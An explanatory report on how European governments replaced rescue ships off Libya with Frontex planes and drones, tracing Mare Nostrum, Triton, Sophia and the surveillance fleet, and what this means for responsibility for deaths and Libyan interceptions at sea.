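# How aerial surveillance replaced rescue ships in the central Mediterranean, and what that did to responsibility for deaths at sea

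## Who is supposed to rescue people in the central Mediterranean?

The central Mediterranean route runs by sea from Libya, Tunisia and, in part, Algeria to Italy and Malta. Between 2014 and 2020, European governments withdrew the naval ships that could rescue people off Libya. In the same period Frontex, the European Union's border and coast guard agency, built up a fleet of chartered planes and drones, which can find boats but not take people aboard. It is disputed whether the duty to act then fell on the agency that saw the boat, the state in charge of that stretch of sea, or the master of the nearest ship. Often a Libyan patrol boat arrived first, and its crew took the passengers back to Libya. Human Rights Watch, which studied the flights with the research group Border Forensics, argues that the surveillance serves these Libyan operations and makes Frontex complicit in what happens to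 the passengers afterwards. Frontex responds that its planes help rescue thousands of people a year and that it is legally required to tell the Libyan authorities about boats in distress in their area.

### The crossing

Frontex puts the area at about 500,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Spain, and compares the boats in it to a van or a small bus in size. Smugglers pack people into these inflatable rubber or wooden boats and send them off with hardly any life vests, food, water or fuel.

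Most people attempting the crossing now leave from Libya, many of them from the east of the country and bound for the Greek island of Crete. Crete is not usually considered part of the central Mediterranean route, but Alarm Phone, a hotline for people in distress at sea, counts crossings to Italy and Crete together. According to UN refugee agency figures in Alarm Phone's *New measures against migration and new routes by people on the move*, about 15,800 people reached Italy from Libya and Tunisia in the first half of 2026, less than half as many as a year earlier, and about 9,000 reached Crete from Libya. Almost no one who leaves from Tunisia now gets through, which Alarm Phone attributes to drone surveillance and violent interceptions by the Tunisian authorities.

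Boats on this route are lost in several common ways. Some capsize. A rubber boat carrying 55 people left al-Zawiya in western Libya at about eleven at night on 5 February 2026 and capsized about six hours later. Two women survived. Other boats lose their engine and drift, and people die of thirst or cold while the hull is still afloat. Of 48 people who left Tobruk on 21 March, 26 were still alive when help reached them after six days adrift without food or water. Nineteen people from another drifting rubber boat died near Lampedusa on 1 April, probably of hypothermia, some of them apparently after the Italian Coast Guard had reached them. Storms can sink boats with everyone aboard. Estimates of the number of people missing after Cyclone Harry in January 2026 range from a few hundred to over a thousand. The approach of another vessel can also sink a crowded boat. Seventeen people died in March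 in a wreck that, according to Alarm Phone, happened as the Libyan Coast Guard tried to board.

The International Organization for Migration recorded 25,927 people dead or missing on the central Mediterranean route from 2014 to 2025, according to *Business as usual* (2026), a joint report by the UN mission in Libya (UNSMIL) and the UN human rights office (OHCHR).

### How rescue at sea works

The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea requires a shipmaster who learns that people are in distress, and who is in a position to help, to go to them as fast as possible, whatever their nationality or legal status. The International Convention on Maritime Search and Rescue requires coastal states to set up search and rescue regions and makes each state responsible for coordinating rescue in its own region. A state does not have to send its own ships. It can ask another state for help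 or direct a merchant or charity vessel to the scene, but it must act urgently and find the most suitable help available.

A search and rescue region makes a state responsible for coordinating rescues there but does not give it sovereignty. Much of the region is international water, where foreign ships may sail and their captains have their own duty to help. A state can therefore be responsible for waters where it has no ships, and a crew that sees a sinking boat may be in a region coordinated by a government other than their own.

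Each region has a rescue coordination centre. Anyone who discovers an emergency must alert the centre responsible for that area, and neighbouring centres normally hear of it too. Staff there need the boat's position and condition, the number of people aboard, and the weather. They then pick the closest or best-equipped vessel, whether it belongs to a coast guard, a navy, a shipping company or a charity, and direct it until the operation ends.

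Italy, Malta, Libya and Tunisia each have a search-and-rescue region in the central Mediterranean. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping body, recognised Tunisia's region only in June 2024, and it overlaps with parts of the Maltese and Libyan ones. Rival authorities hold the west and the east of Libya, and the existing coordination centre is in Tripoli, in the west. In July 2026 the EU settled plans for a second centre in Benghazi, in the east, with Italian and Maltese funding, according to Reuters' *EU agrees rescue centre in eastern Libya as migrant departures rise* (2026). Eighteen Libyans from the two cities finished a first training course in November, according to *IRINI completes first course for Maritime Rescue Coordination Centre operators in Messina* (2026), published by Operation IRINI, the EU's current naval mission in the Mediterranean.

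The duty to rescue depends on whether a boat is in "distress", which the search and rescue convention defines, roughly, as a reasonable certainty that people face grave and imminent danger and need help at once. Frontex says a mayday relay, the radio call that asks every nearby vessel to help, can be justified when a boat is adrift, on fire or sinking, or when people are in the water. The agency warns that misusing the call could cause dangerous confusion during other rescues. Human Rights Watch wants a much broader test, under which any overcrowded, unseaworthy boat on open water is already in peril. The broader test seems to describe the danger better. The al-Zawiya boat capsized six hours after departure, and rescuers who wait until people are in the water will often arrive too late.

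### Where a rescue ends, and why Libya does not qualify

Under International Maritime Organization guidelines, a rescue ends only when survivors reach a "place of safety", where their lives are no longer under threat and they can get food, shelter and medical care. The state responsible for the search and rescue region is primarily responsible for providing such a place or making sure that someone else does. This leaves much open to dispute, because no particular state has to open its port.

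In the statement *The concept of place of safety under international law* (UNHCR, 2022), six UN bodies and experts argue that states must also consider human rights and refugee law when deciding what counts as a place of safety for migrants and refugees. The central rule is non-refoulement, which forbids states from sending people to a place where they face persecution, torture or similar harm. On this reading, a harbour with beds and a clinic is not a place of safety if the guards beat people for ransom. When UNHCR (2022) announced the statement, it conceded that states have no agreed definition of a place of safety in practice.

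The agency has been firm about Libya for years. UNHCR (2020) concluded that the country does not meet the criteria for a place of safety, and asked states not to return anyone there after a rescue. It cited insecurity, arbitrary detention in state-run centres, and serious abuse by militias, traffickers and smugglers. Libya also has no working asylum system. Libyan law makes it a crime to enter, stay in or leave the country irregularly, so people whom a patrol boat brings back have already broken the law by setting out. The penalty is hard labour or a fine, followed by deportation, and refugees are not exempt.

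UNHCR made that judgement during a civil war, but more recent findings from UNSMIL and OHCHR suggest fairly clearly that it still holds. Their investigators interviewed more than 95 migrants, asylum seekers and refugees about events in 2024 and 2025. After landing, some ended up in official detention centres and others in warehouses run by armed groups or traffickers. In a prison in al-Zawiya that inmates called "Osama prison", captors asked for 4,000 dinars (about 700 dollars) per person for release. One man said he was beaten there every day until he escaped after 15 days. The families of 27 Tunisians have had no news of them since January 2024, when the Libyan Coast Guard allegedly stopped their boat.

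Interviews like these cannot show how common each abuse is among people returned to Libya, and Libyan officials made that harder to establish by refusing the UN further visits to detention centres after February 2024. But the accounts come from people of many nationalities, and the investigators checked them against medical reports, photographs and video. The European Commission accepts that nobody can guarantee migrants' safety in Libya, according to the medical charity MSF, which wants Europe to stop funding Libyan border forces. EU officials defend the cooperation as necessary to improve safety at sea, fight smuggling and reduce deaths, they told Reuters.

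### Rescue and interception

A rescue and an interception can look the same from a distance, since in both a larger vessel takes people off a small one. Here, "interception" means that Libyan or Tunisian forces stop a boat and take its passengers back to North Africa. Libyan officials generally call this rescue. On 27 November 2026, the coast guard in eastern Libya announced that it had rescued 240 people from eight boats. It had then handed them to the Department for Combating Illegal Migration for repatriation (Xinhua, *Libyan coast guard rescues 240 migrants*, 2026). The department also runs Libya's official migrant detention centres.

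The label "rescue" is sometimes at least partly accurate. Xinhua's *Libya rescues 56 migrants off eastern coast* (2026) describes an inflatable boat 100 nautical miles north of Tobruk. People that far out in an inflatable are in danger on almost any definition, and the Libyan crew may well have saved their lives. But the coast guard took all 56 to a naval base for "legal procedures", and 46 of them came from Sudan and Eritrea, whose nationals UNHCR registers in Libya as people who may need protection. An operation can break the rule against refoulement even if it saves people from drowning.

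The other difference is the use of force. UNSMIL and OHCHR collected accounts of Libyan crews firing shots near boats, hitting passengers with gun butts and threatening to throw them overboard. A Syrian with maritime training said a Libyan Coast Guard vessel deliberately rammed his boat in Malta's search and rescue region in May 2024. Libyan forces returned 21,762 people to Libya in 2024 and 27,116 in 2025.

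### Who is at sea, and who is watching

Private companies operate Frontex's aircraft and send live video to a situation centre in Warsaw, where staff decide when to raise an alert and with whom. The agency insists that it does not cooperate with the Libyan authorities in any capacity and only informs their coordination centre, as it must. It is legally contested whether the people who operate an aircraft have a duty to do more than that.

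The Italian Coast Guard does most of the state rescue work on the European side, much of it close to Lampedusa but some well inside Malta's search and rescue region. Malta does very little by comparison. From January to April 2026, Alarm Phone knew of only one person the Maltese authorities had brought to Malta, a man found on wreckage. It accuses Malta's rescue coordination centre of leaving calls unanswered. Alarm Phone is a campaign group that opposes Frontex and European border policy altogether, but the Italian rescues in Malta's region are consistent with that accusation.

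Several forces operate from Libya. In the west, the Libyan Coast Guard belongs to the defence ministry and the General Administration of Coastal Security to the interior ministry. In the east, the Tareq Bin Ziyad battalion and a unit called the Frogmen, both under commander Khalifa Haftar's army, have taken over policing at sea. The EU formally recognises only the government in Tripoli, but it has agreed to spend a further €25 million on border management, rescue and anti-smuggling work in Haftar's territory, according to Reuters' *EU expands migration cooperation with eastern Libya through new funding* (2026). Some men in these forces have had a direct stake in smuggling. *Refoulement des migrants vers la Libye* (Fayol and Harari, 2026) describes the career of Abd al-Rahman al-Milad, or "Bija", a coast guard commander whom the UN had sanctioned over trafficking before gunmen killed him in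 2024.

The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2026) counted 21 charity ships and five charity reconnaissance planes in service at the end of June 2026. The planes look for boats in distress for the charities, roughly as Frontex's aircraft do for the coast guards. The planes of the German group Sea-Watch found 44 such boats in the first half of the year (Sea-Watch, *Factsheet January June 2026*, 2026). According to FRA, five European states have opened 105 administrative or criminal proceedings that affect the charities' work since 2017. One recurring dispute is over who coordinates rescues, and Italy has detained ships whose crews refused to report their rescues to the Libyan authorities.

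Alarm Phone is a hotline with no ships. Its volunteers take calls from boats, pass their positions to coordination centres and nearby vessels, and record what happens next. From January to April 2026, they recorded 151 interceptions by Libyan forces, at least 40 boats rescued by the Italian Coast Guard and 38 by charity ships. The Libyan figure is almost double the other two combined, though Alarm Phone hears of only part of what happens and did not count every rescue that Italy coordinated.

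Merchant ships are often the nearest vessels, and their masters have the clearest duty to rescue people but the least say over what happens afterwards. On 11 March 2026 the crew of the *Nexus* picked up 35 people on their way to Crete. The captain told Alarm Phone that the Greek Coast Guard threatened to arrest him and his crew if they landed the group there, and that Greece, Italy and Malta all refused responsibility. He did not want to go to Libya because he knew it was unsafe, but he went under pressure from the company. A day later, relatives heard from the passengers, who were in a detention centre in Tobruk.

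## How did rescue ships leave and aircraft take their place?

### Mare Nostrum, 2013–14

Merchant crews could once expect far more help in these waters. More than 300 people drowned near Lampedusa on 3 October 2013, and another boat sank on 11 October. A week later the Italian government sent the navy into the Strait of Sicily to save lives and catch smugglers, in an operation called Mare Nostrum. The Italian Navy (2014) reports that the operation's units assisted more than 152,000 people in the first year, and that navy ships rescued over 95,000. Thirty-two ships and two submarines took part, with about 900 military personnel on duty on an average day.

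The core of the force was an amphibious ship, a large vessel that can carry landing craft, with an infirmary on board. Two corvettes and two patrol vessels sailed with it. The Italian Navy also flew helicopters, planes with infrared cameras and two small drones based on the amphibious ship. Early in the operation, Difesa Online reports, the crew of an Italian Air Force Predator drone was the first to spot one boat, and navy ships then picked up the passengers. So drones were already flying over the central Mediterranean before the rescue ships left, but in 2014 an officer who received a sighting could still send a warship.

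Mare Nostrum cost Italy about €9 million a month, according to *Mare Europaeum*, a briefing from the EU Institute for Security Studies. The EU contributed €1.8 million in total, enough to fund about six days. Italy ended the operation on 31 October 2014 because of the cost and because the government did not want to keep paying for it alone, according to UNHCR's *How 150,000 people were saved in the Mediterranean*.

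### Triton and Themis

Two months before the navy left, Frontex staff warned that withdrawing the naval ships would probably mean more deaths unless governments planned the withdrawal properly and announced it well in advance. The warning appeared in an internal plan from late August, *Concept of reinforced joint operation tackling the migratory flows towards Italy* (2014). Staff also wrote that extra Frontex planes and patrol ships could not replace Mare Nostrum. The agency's main business was border control, and an operation on that scale would cost far more than it had.

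They proposed a smaller operation closer to Italy. In this first plan, coastal patrol vessels would stay near the shore while planes flew along the outer edge of the area, found boats early and reported any in distress to the rescue coordination centres.

The new operation, Triton, began on 1 November 2014. The European Commission (2014) announced five aircraft and seven vessels for a zone that extended only 30 nautical miles from the Italian coast. The budget was €2.9 million a month, about a third of what Italy had been spending. The EU's home affairs commissioner and the head of Frontex both said that Triton would not replace Mare Nostrum, according to Agence Europe's *Operation Triton focused on border control not rescue*. In a memo reproduced in Wired-Gov's *Frontex Joint Operation 'Triton'* (2014), the Commission made the same point and told Italy to keep up "substantial efforts using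 national means". Italy's coast guard carried on, but the dedicated naval force off Libya was gone. In Triton's first months, rescuers saved almost 19,500 people, and the Commission credited Triton directly with just under 6,000 of those rescues.

Then, in April 2015, some 700 people drowned off Libya in one disaster, and European governments sent ships back. Frontex (2015) extended Triton's area to 138 nautical miles south of Sicily and promised six offshore patrol vessels, 12 patrol boats, three planes and two helicopters for the summer. Frontex put the operation's budget for the year at €38 million, still only a little over €3 million a month. The Commission said the larger operation would cover the same area as Mare Nostrum, according to Agence Europe's *Operation Triton to be on same scale as Mare nostrum* (2015).

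Triton grew from seven vessels at its start to 18 in the summer of 2015, so the number of ships did not fall steadily. Most of the 18 were patrol boats, however, and none could take aboard as many people as an amphibious ship. In February 2018 Frontex replaced Triton with Operation Themis.

### Operation Sophia loses its ships

The EU also responded to the April disaster with a military mission, Operation Sophia, which it launched on 22 June 2015 under Italian command to break up the smuggling business off Libya. Governments later expanded the mission to include training the Libyan Coast Guard and enforcing a UN arms embargo. Search and rescue was never formally part of the mission, as EuroMed Rights' *Suspension of Operation Sophia naval means* (2019) points out, but its crews had the same duty to rescue as any others. The EU said they rescued almost 49,000 people, according to an Associated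 Press story on infotel.ca (2019), while other reports from the same week give 45,000. By either count, Sophia's crews rescued about half as many people in nearly four years as Italy's navy had in one.

Sophia's crews took the people they rescued to Italian ports. The Italian government that came to power in 2018 would no longer accept this. It wanted other EU states to take in some of these people and threatened to block the mission unless the rules changed. Other governments refused to take in people who had first landed in another country. In December 2018 the member states could agree only to extend the mission by three months.

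Germany withdrew its frigate, the *Augsburg*, early in 2019. Its defence minister, Ursula von der Leyen, complained that the Italian commanders had stationed the ship in "the most far-flung corners of the Mediterranean", well away from the boats, according to DW's *EU 'to suspend ship patrols' on migrant mission* (2019). That left the mission with an Italian frigate and a Spanish patrol vessel. It still had seven aircraft from five countries, which Fiorenza lists in *EU suspends Operation 'Sophia' naval patrols in Mediterranean*.

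On 26 March 2019, negotiators in Brussels reached a compromise to extend Sophia for six months without ships. The operation would increase air surveillance and continue training the Libyan Coast Guard. The next day, Commission spokeswoman Maja Kocijancic said that without ships the operation "will not be able to effectively implement its mandate", which was to combat smuggling and arms trafficking. Her statement suggests that the governments withdrew the ships for some reason other than aircraft being able to do this work just as well.

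Money was the reason in 2014, but it does not seem to have been the reason this time either. On the same day, a German foreign ministry spokesman said Berlin was still ready to contribute ships if the conditions were right, and named the one that mattered, a fair system for landing the people rescued. The governments had ships to send but had not agreed on where to land those people. When a naval ship meets a sinking boat, it takes people aboard, and some country then has to let them ashore. A plane takes no one aboard. By keeping the planes and sending the ships home, the governments settled their quarrel over ports without any of them having to accept more people.

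MSF called the decision "irresponsible and reckless". EuroMed Rights, a network of human rights groups, argued that European governments were handing all responsibility for rescue to the Libyans. France and Italy were offering or delivering boats to the Libyans at the time.

The EU replaced Sophia with Operation IRINI in March 2020 and made the arms embargo its main task. IRINI has ships, but according to Sea-Watch it uses only aircraft on the central Mediterranean migration route.

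### Frontex builds up an air fleet

Frontex had started chartering planes well before the governments recalled Sophia's ships. When Triton began, the agency owned no ships or aircraft and depended on whatever member states lent it. It had been allowed to lease equipment since 2011, and new regulations in 2016 and 2019 widened its powers to lease and buy. After a small trial with a British company in 2013, it signed two-year contracts for chartered planes in 2015. The contracts were worth €7.8 million, nearly all of it for flights over the sea.

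Frontex's regular flights began in 2017, first for Italy. The crews spotted 1,960 people in boats on the Mediterranean that year and 4,924 in the central Mediterranean in 2018. Flight hours across all of Europe's borders rose from about 1,800 in 2018 to 2,754 in 2019 and more than 4,700 in 2020. Frontex raised the contract ceiling to €14.5 million in 2017, signed new contracts with a budget of €27 million in 2019, and invited bids in 2021 for another two years of flights at about €101.5 million.

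Frontex also turned to drones alongside the planes. In 2018 and 2019 it paid the Italian company Leonardo €1.7 million for trial flights from Lampedusa, and Airbus €4.75 million for trials from Crete with the Heron, an Israeli-built drone. In autumn 2019 Frontex asked for bids on a permanent service. The drones had to be able to stay up for at least 20 hours and work as far as 250 nautical miles from a base in Malta, Italy or Greece. Leonardo, which had also bid, challenged the 20-hour requirement in court as excessive and lost. Frontex split the €50 million contract between Airbus, which again supplied the Heron, and a British company part-owned by the Israeli arms maker Elbit.

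Airbus made a first test flight from Malta's international airport on 30 April 2021, and the Heron was flying missions soon afterwards, mostly over the Libyan search and rescue region. Frontex and the European Maritime Safety Agency both bought drones. In 2019 The Observer found three drone contracts worth £95 million in total, two of them signed by the safety agency, whose drones can also supply Frontex with intelligence.

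Estimates of the total cost differ widely. The transparency group FragDenStaat, in research with Sea-Watch from August 2021, counted €100 million spent on air equipment since 2015. The Italian outlet Altreconomia later estimated that more than €500 million was spent on aerial surveillance in the Mediterranean between 2017 and 2024. The known contracts and tenders up to 2021 allowed Frontex to spend at most roughly €200 million, for borders all over Europe. The larger estimate can only be right if spending rose steeply after 2021. That is quite possible, since the agency's whole budget was growing fast, but the contracts up to 2021 do not establish it.

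Over the same years Frontex spent nothing on leasing or buying ships, according to FragDenStaat's *Defund Frontex, Build a European Search and Rescue Programme*, even though ships were what it lacked. Every year Frontex tells member states what equipment it needs, and they offer what they are willing to lend. The table gives the share of its requests that they met across all its operations.

| Year | Vessels | Aircraft |
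|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 48% (offshore vessels only) | 100% |
| 2017 | 73% | 100% |
| 2018 | 71% | 100% |
| 2019 | 11% | 37% |

For three years, member states lent Frontex every aircraft it asked for but too few ships, and Frontex hired more aircraft. FragDenStaat concludes that the agency avoided ships because a ship's crew would have had to rescue people. The Observer similarly described the drones as part of an "apparent effort" to watch the sea without getting drawn into rescues.

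The shift to aircraft also has more innocent explanations. Chartering a patrol ship with a crew is probably harder than chartering a small plane, and a plane can search far more sea in a day. Frontex did look into leasing a ship. It was studying whether it could lease an offshore patrol vessel in 2017, promised a pilot project in 2018, and in February 2020 invited companies to discuss a single coastal patrol vessel for Greece, but by August 2021 it had not advertised a contract. Price is a weaker explanation. Frontex's 2014 plan for Triton budgeted €530,000 a month for a surveillance plane and €340,000 for a coastal patrol vessel, although a large offshore ship would presumably cost much more.

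Over four years of studies, Frontex didn't lease a single ship, while it placed repeated and growing orders for aircraft. This suggests that ships were a low priority, but it doesn't prove what the agency's managers intended, and FragDenStaat and Sea-Watch were campaigning to have the agency defunded. Member states share the blame, because they held most of Europe's patrol ships and lent Frontex about one in nine of the vessels it wanted in 2019, the year Sophia lost its own ships.

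### A Libyan rescue region

Until 2018 the coordination centre in Rome handled most emergencies off Libya, because no Libyan authority could. In 2017 Frontex reported its planes' sightings only to the Italian centre. That same year the Italian Coast Guard began setting up a centre in Tripoli with EU money. In 2018 Libya declared a search and rescue region that extends 74 nautical miles into international waters. Italy, Malta and the EU missions then began to report boats in that area to the Libyan authorities.

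The Libyan centre existed mostly on paper for some time. As late as 2021, neither the Commission nor the Council, which represents the member states, could say where it was, and the EU was paying for a makeshift version in a container. The declaration still mattered a great deal, because when Sophia's last ships went home in spring 2019, Libya was formally in charge of the waters they had left and had a coast guard, trained by Sophia, to send there. Without the Libyan region, European governments would have found it much harder to defend a mission that could see boats but not reach them.

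### Keeping the charity ships in port

Charities had sent their own ships to fill part of the gap. In 2018 and 2019 the Italian government refused to let charity ships or EU vessels, including those of Operation Sophia, land rescued people in Italian ports. Since then, instead of closing its ports, it has fined and detained charity ships and made them take long detours, mainly under a January 2023 decree named after the interior minister, Matteo Piantedosi, and a second decree from 2024.

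By Sea-Watch's count, more than 40 detentions since the 2023 decree have kept ships out of service for a combined total of nearly three years. Five of those detentions, totaling 145 days, were in the first half of 2026.

The *Trotamar III* is a typical case. Its crew rescued 25 people from a dinghy on 30 June 2026. They had told the Italian centre as soon as they saw the dinghy, but they would not contact the Libyan centre because they feared it would send a patrol boat to take the people back. Italy ordered the ship to stay in port for 45 days and fined its owners €10,000, according to borderline-europe's *Central Mediterranean Info* (2026), a monthly bulletin from a German campaign group. A court in Agrigento released the ship after 29 days but upheld the fine.

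In July the authorities also detained the *Louise Michel*. Its crew had pulled six people from the water, who said the Libyan Coast Guard had forced them to jump at gunpoint. The crew then declined an order to sail to Catania, saying the trip would take the ship's fuel below its safety reserve. The authorities gave them a closer port, then detained the ship for disobeying the original order.

Sending a rescue ship to a distant port has much the same effect as detaining it briefly, because the ship is not looking for boats on the way there or back. After two rescues on 8 and 9 July 2026, the *Sea-Watch 5* was near Lampedusa with 50 people aboard. Italy sent it to Carrara, in Tuscany, four days away. Italian authorities have the right to choose the port, but it is hard to see how four more days at sea benefit the people rescued, who included a pregnant woman.

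Charities often win when they challenge ship detentions in court. In the first half of 2026 Italian judges suspended at least five detentions, and in seven other cases they ruled that earlier detentions had been unlawful. Some rulings came years later, such as one by a court in Trapani in April 2026 on a detention from October 2023, so a crew can miss a season at sea even if the detention was unlawful. In April 2026 the Italian government also introduced a "naval blockade" bill, which borderline-europe warns could restrict or even criminalise civilian rescue. Six UN experts wrote to the government in July to raise concerns about the bill.

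### Did aircraft really replace the ships?

The EU's own missions off Libya more or less replaced ships with aircraft. A single decision withdrew Sophia's ships but kept its aircraft, and IRINI has kept that arrangement on the migration route. Frontex made the same change without any such decision. In April 2021, as many as 130 people died off Libya in a boat that a Frontex plane had spotted. The agency later told journalists that it had no vessels in the central Mediterranean at the time.

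Closer to Italy, aircraft have replaced rescue ships to a much smaller extent, and state vessels still do most of the rescuing. Borderline-europe recorded 1,479 people arriving in Italy by sea in July 2026. Italian authorities had rescued 953 of them (64 percent), charities 370, and merchant crews 19. Fifteen people reached Italian waters on their own. Frontex was involved in rescuing the remaining 122, so the agency was not purely an observer in 2026. The interior ministry counts more arrivals than borderline-europe could verify, but the share rescued by each group is unlikely to be very different.

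These percentages leave out everyone who did not reach Italy. In the same month, borderline-europe recorded 1,230 people whom patrol boats stopped and took back to Libya. If they are included, Italian vessels picked up only about a third of the people who either reached Italy or were returned to Libya, and Libyan forces picked up more than any other group.

Where ships patrol is a better measure of the lost rescue capacity than how many people they rescue. Italy's navy rescued 95,000 people in Mare Nostrum's first year, but far fewer people now reach the waters where Italian crews could find them, so a low number of rescues in July 2026 does not by itself mean too few ships. European governments withdrew large vessels that patrolled close to the Libyan coast and could take on hundreds of people at a time. Italy kept mainly the coast guard around Lampedusa, and a patrol vessel in harbour there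 is little help to a boat that sinks twelve hours short of the island.

Charity ships cover some of that southern water, but only eight of the 21 were operating in the central Mediterranean in July. A European admiral cannot redeploy them when a plane finds a boat, and Frontex does not always answer when they call. On the evening of 30 March 2026, the crew of a Frontex plane sent two mayday relays for a rubber boat with about 70 people aboard. The charity ship *Aurora* radioed the plane several times for more details and got no reply, according to Sea-Watch, and then could not find the boat in bad weather.

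Aircraft took over surveillance from the ships, whose rescue work was only partly replaced. Charities and merchant crews took on some of it, and Libyan patrol boats took on a large part.

### More drones and a bigger Frontex

European governments now plan to spend much more on surveillance. On 2 October 2026, as it prepared to strengthen Frontex's role, the Commission announced another €130 million for member states to spend on drone technology, according to Euronews' *EU adds €130 million to drone funding in border security push* (2026). Member states had already received €250 million in December 2025 and €169 million earlier in 2026 for surveillance drones and related equipment, which Frontex can also use. The total is now more than half a billion euros, according to The Brussels Times' *EU boosts counter-drone efforts with €130m funding injection* (2026). Some of the money will pay for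 systems that detect or stop hostile drones, so not all of it concerns migrants or the Mediterranean. The Commission has not said how much will go to the sea border with Libya.

On 27 October the Commission proposed a new regulation for Frontex. The agency's corps of border officers, due to reach 10,000 in 2027, would grow to 30,000, including a reserve of 17,000 who would normally work for their own governments. Frontex would also get wider powers to acquire, lease and co-own equipment, and could buy digital and AI-enabled tools jointly with member states, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposes major Frontex overhaul with bigger force, expanded powers* (2026). The idea goes back at least to July 2024, when von der Leyen, by then president of the Commission, promised the agency "state-of-the art technology for surveillance", according to Statewatch's *Frontex mandate review 2026*.

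The Commission wants to roughly double Frontex's funding, from almost €6 billion in the current budget period to €11.8 billion for 2028 to 2034, according to The Brussels Times' *EU border control* (2026). The agency has grown on that scale before. It had about €90 million a year for operations when Triton began, and its annual budget passed €1 billion for the first time in 2025, according to *Frontex takes command* (2026).

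Frontex may not be able to use so much money well. The EU's auditors found in 2021 that it was not effective enough at helping states manage their borders, and doubted that it could handle its new, larger role. When they checked again three years later, Frontex had still not carried out some of their recommendations. Tineke Strik, a Green member of the European Parliament, accuses the Commission of "pandering to populism". Parliament and the member states still have to negotiate the proposal, so it may change a good deal.

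Frontex could buy rescue-capable ships under its new powers. But it has been free to lease ships since 2011, and it leased none in the following decade.

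## How does the surveillance work, and who is told when a boat is seen?

### Planes, drones and the companies that fly them

In May 2026 Frontex had five aircraft on Lampedusa and Malta, the two islands nearest the route from western Libya. A crewed plane called Eagle 1, a drone called Falcon 1 and a plane from Luxembourg flew from Lampedusa. Another plane, Eagle 3, and the drone Heron 1 flew from Malta. Frontex also had three planes in Sicily, Calabria and Sardinia, and three aircraft on Crete, including a second Heron, according to slides it presented to an EU working group on search and rescue (Frontex, 2026).

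Frontex uses these aircraft in two ways. In joint operations such as Themis, it agrees on an area and a plan with a host country, and both ships and planes take part. In what it calls multipurpose aerial surveillance, a member state asks Frontex to watch the sea beyond the EU's borders, and Frontex sends only aircraft. Its staff explained this to investigators from the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, during a visit to Warsaw in November 2023. In 2025 Frontex counted 851 sightings connected with search and rescue across all its sea areas, and 782 of them came from flights outside joint operations. So when a crew finds a boat in trouble, the operation usually has no Frontex ship to send.

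The member state that requests a flight has some say over where it goes. Malta once insisted that Frontex get its formal consent before surveying the Maltese search and rescue region. Malta dropped this requirement after talks, and the standard request form now rules out territorial limits.

Frontex drafts the orders for each flight a day ahead, and private contractors do most of the flying. Frontex (2023) explained in a letter to the European Commission that the contractor's pilot in command is responsible for safety and for all radio contact with air traffic control. A company representative sits with Frontex staff in Warsaw and tells them when a flight must change plan. Between January 2022 and February 2023, Libyan air traffic controllers told Frontex aircraft six times to leave their airspace or stay out of it. Two drones and two crewed planes obeyed. The other two times, both on 7 September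 2022, the controllers gave no reason and the crews flew on. Frontex stressed that it had no direct contact with the Libyan controllers, because talking to them was the pilot's job.

The drones' main advantage is that they can stay out much longer than planes. When Frontex (2026) announced its 1,000th surveillance mission of the year, its planes had flown just over 5,060 hours, or about five hours per mission. Frontex required its large drones to be able to fly for at least 20 hours. In The Irish Times' *Israeli drones an essential part of EU's attempt to stop refugees* (2024), a former Sea-Watch spokesman said he believed the Heron could stay up for 30 hours, compared with a maximum of eight for the charity's own planes.

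Actual flights can be shorter. Human Rights Watch and Border Forensics reconstructed one by the Malta drone on 30 July 2021 that lasted just over 14 hours. At 05:20 GMT the drone turned sharply west and flew a loop. At 08:00 it looped again, where a small wooden boat carrying about 20 men would have been if it had kept heading north. The researchers concluded that the drone had probably found the boat and come back to check on it. They had only the flight path and said they would need Frontex's records to be certain, but it is hard to think of a better explanation for the loops.

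The aircraft carry video and thermal cameras. Thermal images can reveal body heat below deck, where many of a wooden boat's passengers may be out of sight. Riccardo Gatti, who led rescues on MSF's ship *Geo Barents*, told The Irish Times that Frontex had military-grade equipment while his crew had radios, binoculars and public tracking websites. They could see about nine nautical miles from the bridge.

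Most of what the aircraft find has nothing to do with migration. Around the time of the 1,000th mission, Frontex had counted about 7,900 detections on land and at sea so far that year. By mid-May it had recorded 195 sightings connected with search and rescue in its main sea operations. The crew on the 1,000th mission, off Cabo Verde, logged 73 contacts and reported nothing suspicious.

### Satellites and Eurosur

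The surveillance flights formally belong to Eurosur, a network through which Frontex and national border authorities share information about the EU's external borders. Each country's national coordination centre for Eurosur is separate from its rescue coordination centre. Frontex can also request satellite images for Eurosur from Copernicus, the EU's Earth-observation programme, according to the European Ombudsman's February 2024 *Decision on how the European Border and Coast Guard Agency (Frontex) complies*.

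Eurosur's "fusion services" combine satellite images, position signals from ships, weather data and other information. Software tracks vessels, predicts where they are going and flags unusual movements for an analyst to check.

This software is probably much better at tracking freighters than rubber boats. Large ships broadcast their identity and position, so it can detect when one stops or leaves its usual route, but migrant boats normally broadcast nothing. A satellite may photograph a migrant boat, but the boat will have moved by the time anyone looks at the image. Satellites can help show where to look for these boats, but someone usually still has to fly there.

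### What happens in Warsaw

A team is on duty around the clock in the European Surveillance Room, where the live video arrives. It consists of a team leader, who makes the decisions, a Frontex reporting officer, and one or two officers from the country that asked for the flight, who cover law enforcement and rescue. The officer covering rescue keeps in touch with that country's rescue coordination centre.

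When the team sees a boat that may be in trouble, it writes a sighting report. The report describes sea conditions, the boat's course and speed, how seaworthy it looks, how well it is floating, how many people are visible, what the thermal camera shows and whether there are life jackets or other safety equipment. Frontex immediately sends the report to the rescue centre responsible for the area, to other centres concerned and to its own Fundamental Rights Office, which has independent status.

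The aircraft then stays to watch if it can, but it may have to leave because of low fuel, worsening weather or another boat to check on. The rescue centre running the operation can also order it away or close the airspace. Once a centre is in charge, Frontex can offer to send another aircraft, but it needs the centre's agreement unless its flight plan already covers the area.

Frontex says it cannot officially declare a boat in distress, because only a rescue coordination centre can do that. Human Rights Watch's *Submission to The EU Ombudsman's inquiry* (2023) points out that this is hard to reconcile with the agency's own practice. Frontex incident reports have classified some boats as "vessels requiring immediate rescue", and the agency told the Commission that its aircraft can assess whether a boat is in distress. Frontex staff in Warsaw plainly do judge how much danger people are in,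 but the agency's position is that this judgement does not bind anyone else.

The team bases its assessment on what Frontex can verify itself. If a charity passes on a message from the passengers, Frontex forwards it and tries to confirm it, but it told the Ombudsman that it cannot take unverified information into account. This seems too strict, because a camera can show that a boat is moving steadily but not that its fuel is nearly gone or that a passenger needs a doctor, which the people on board know best. The Ombudsman asked Frontex to reconsider how it uses such reports.

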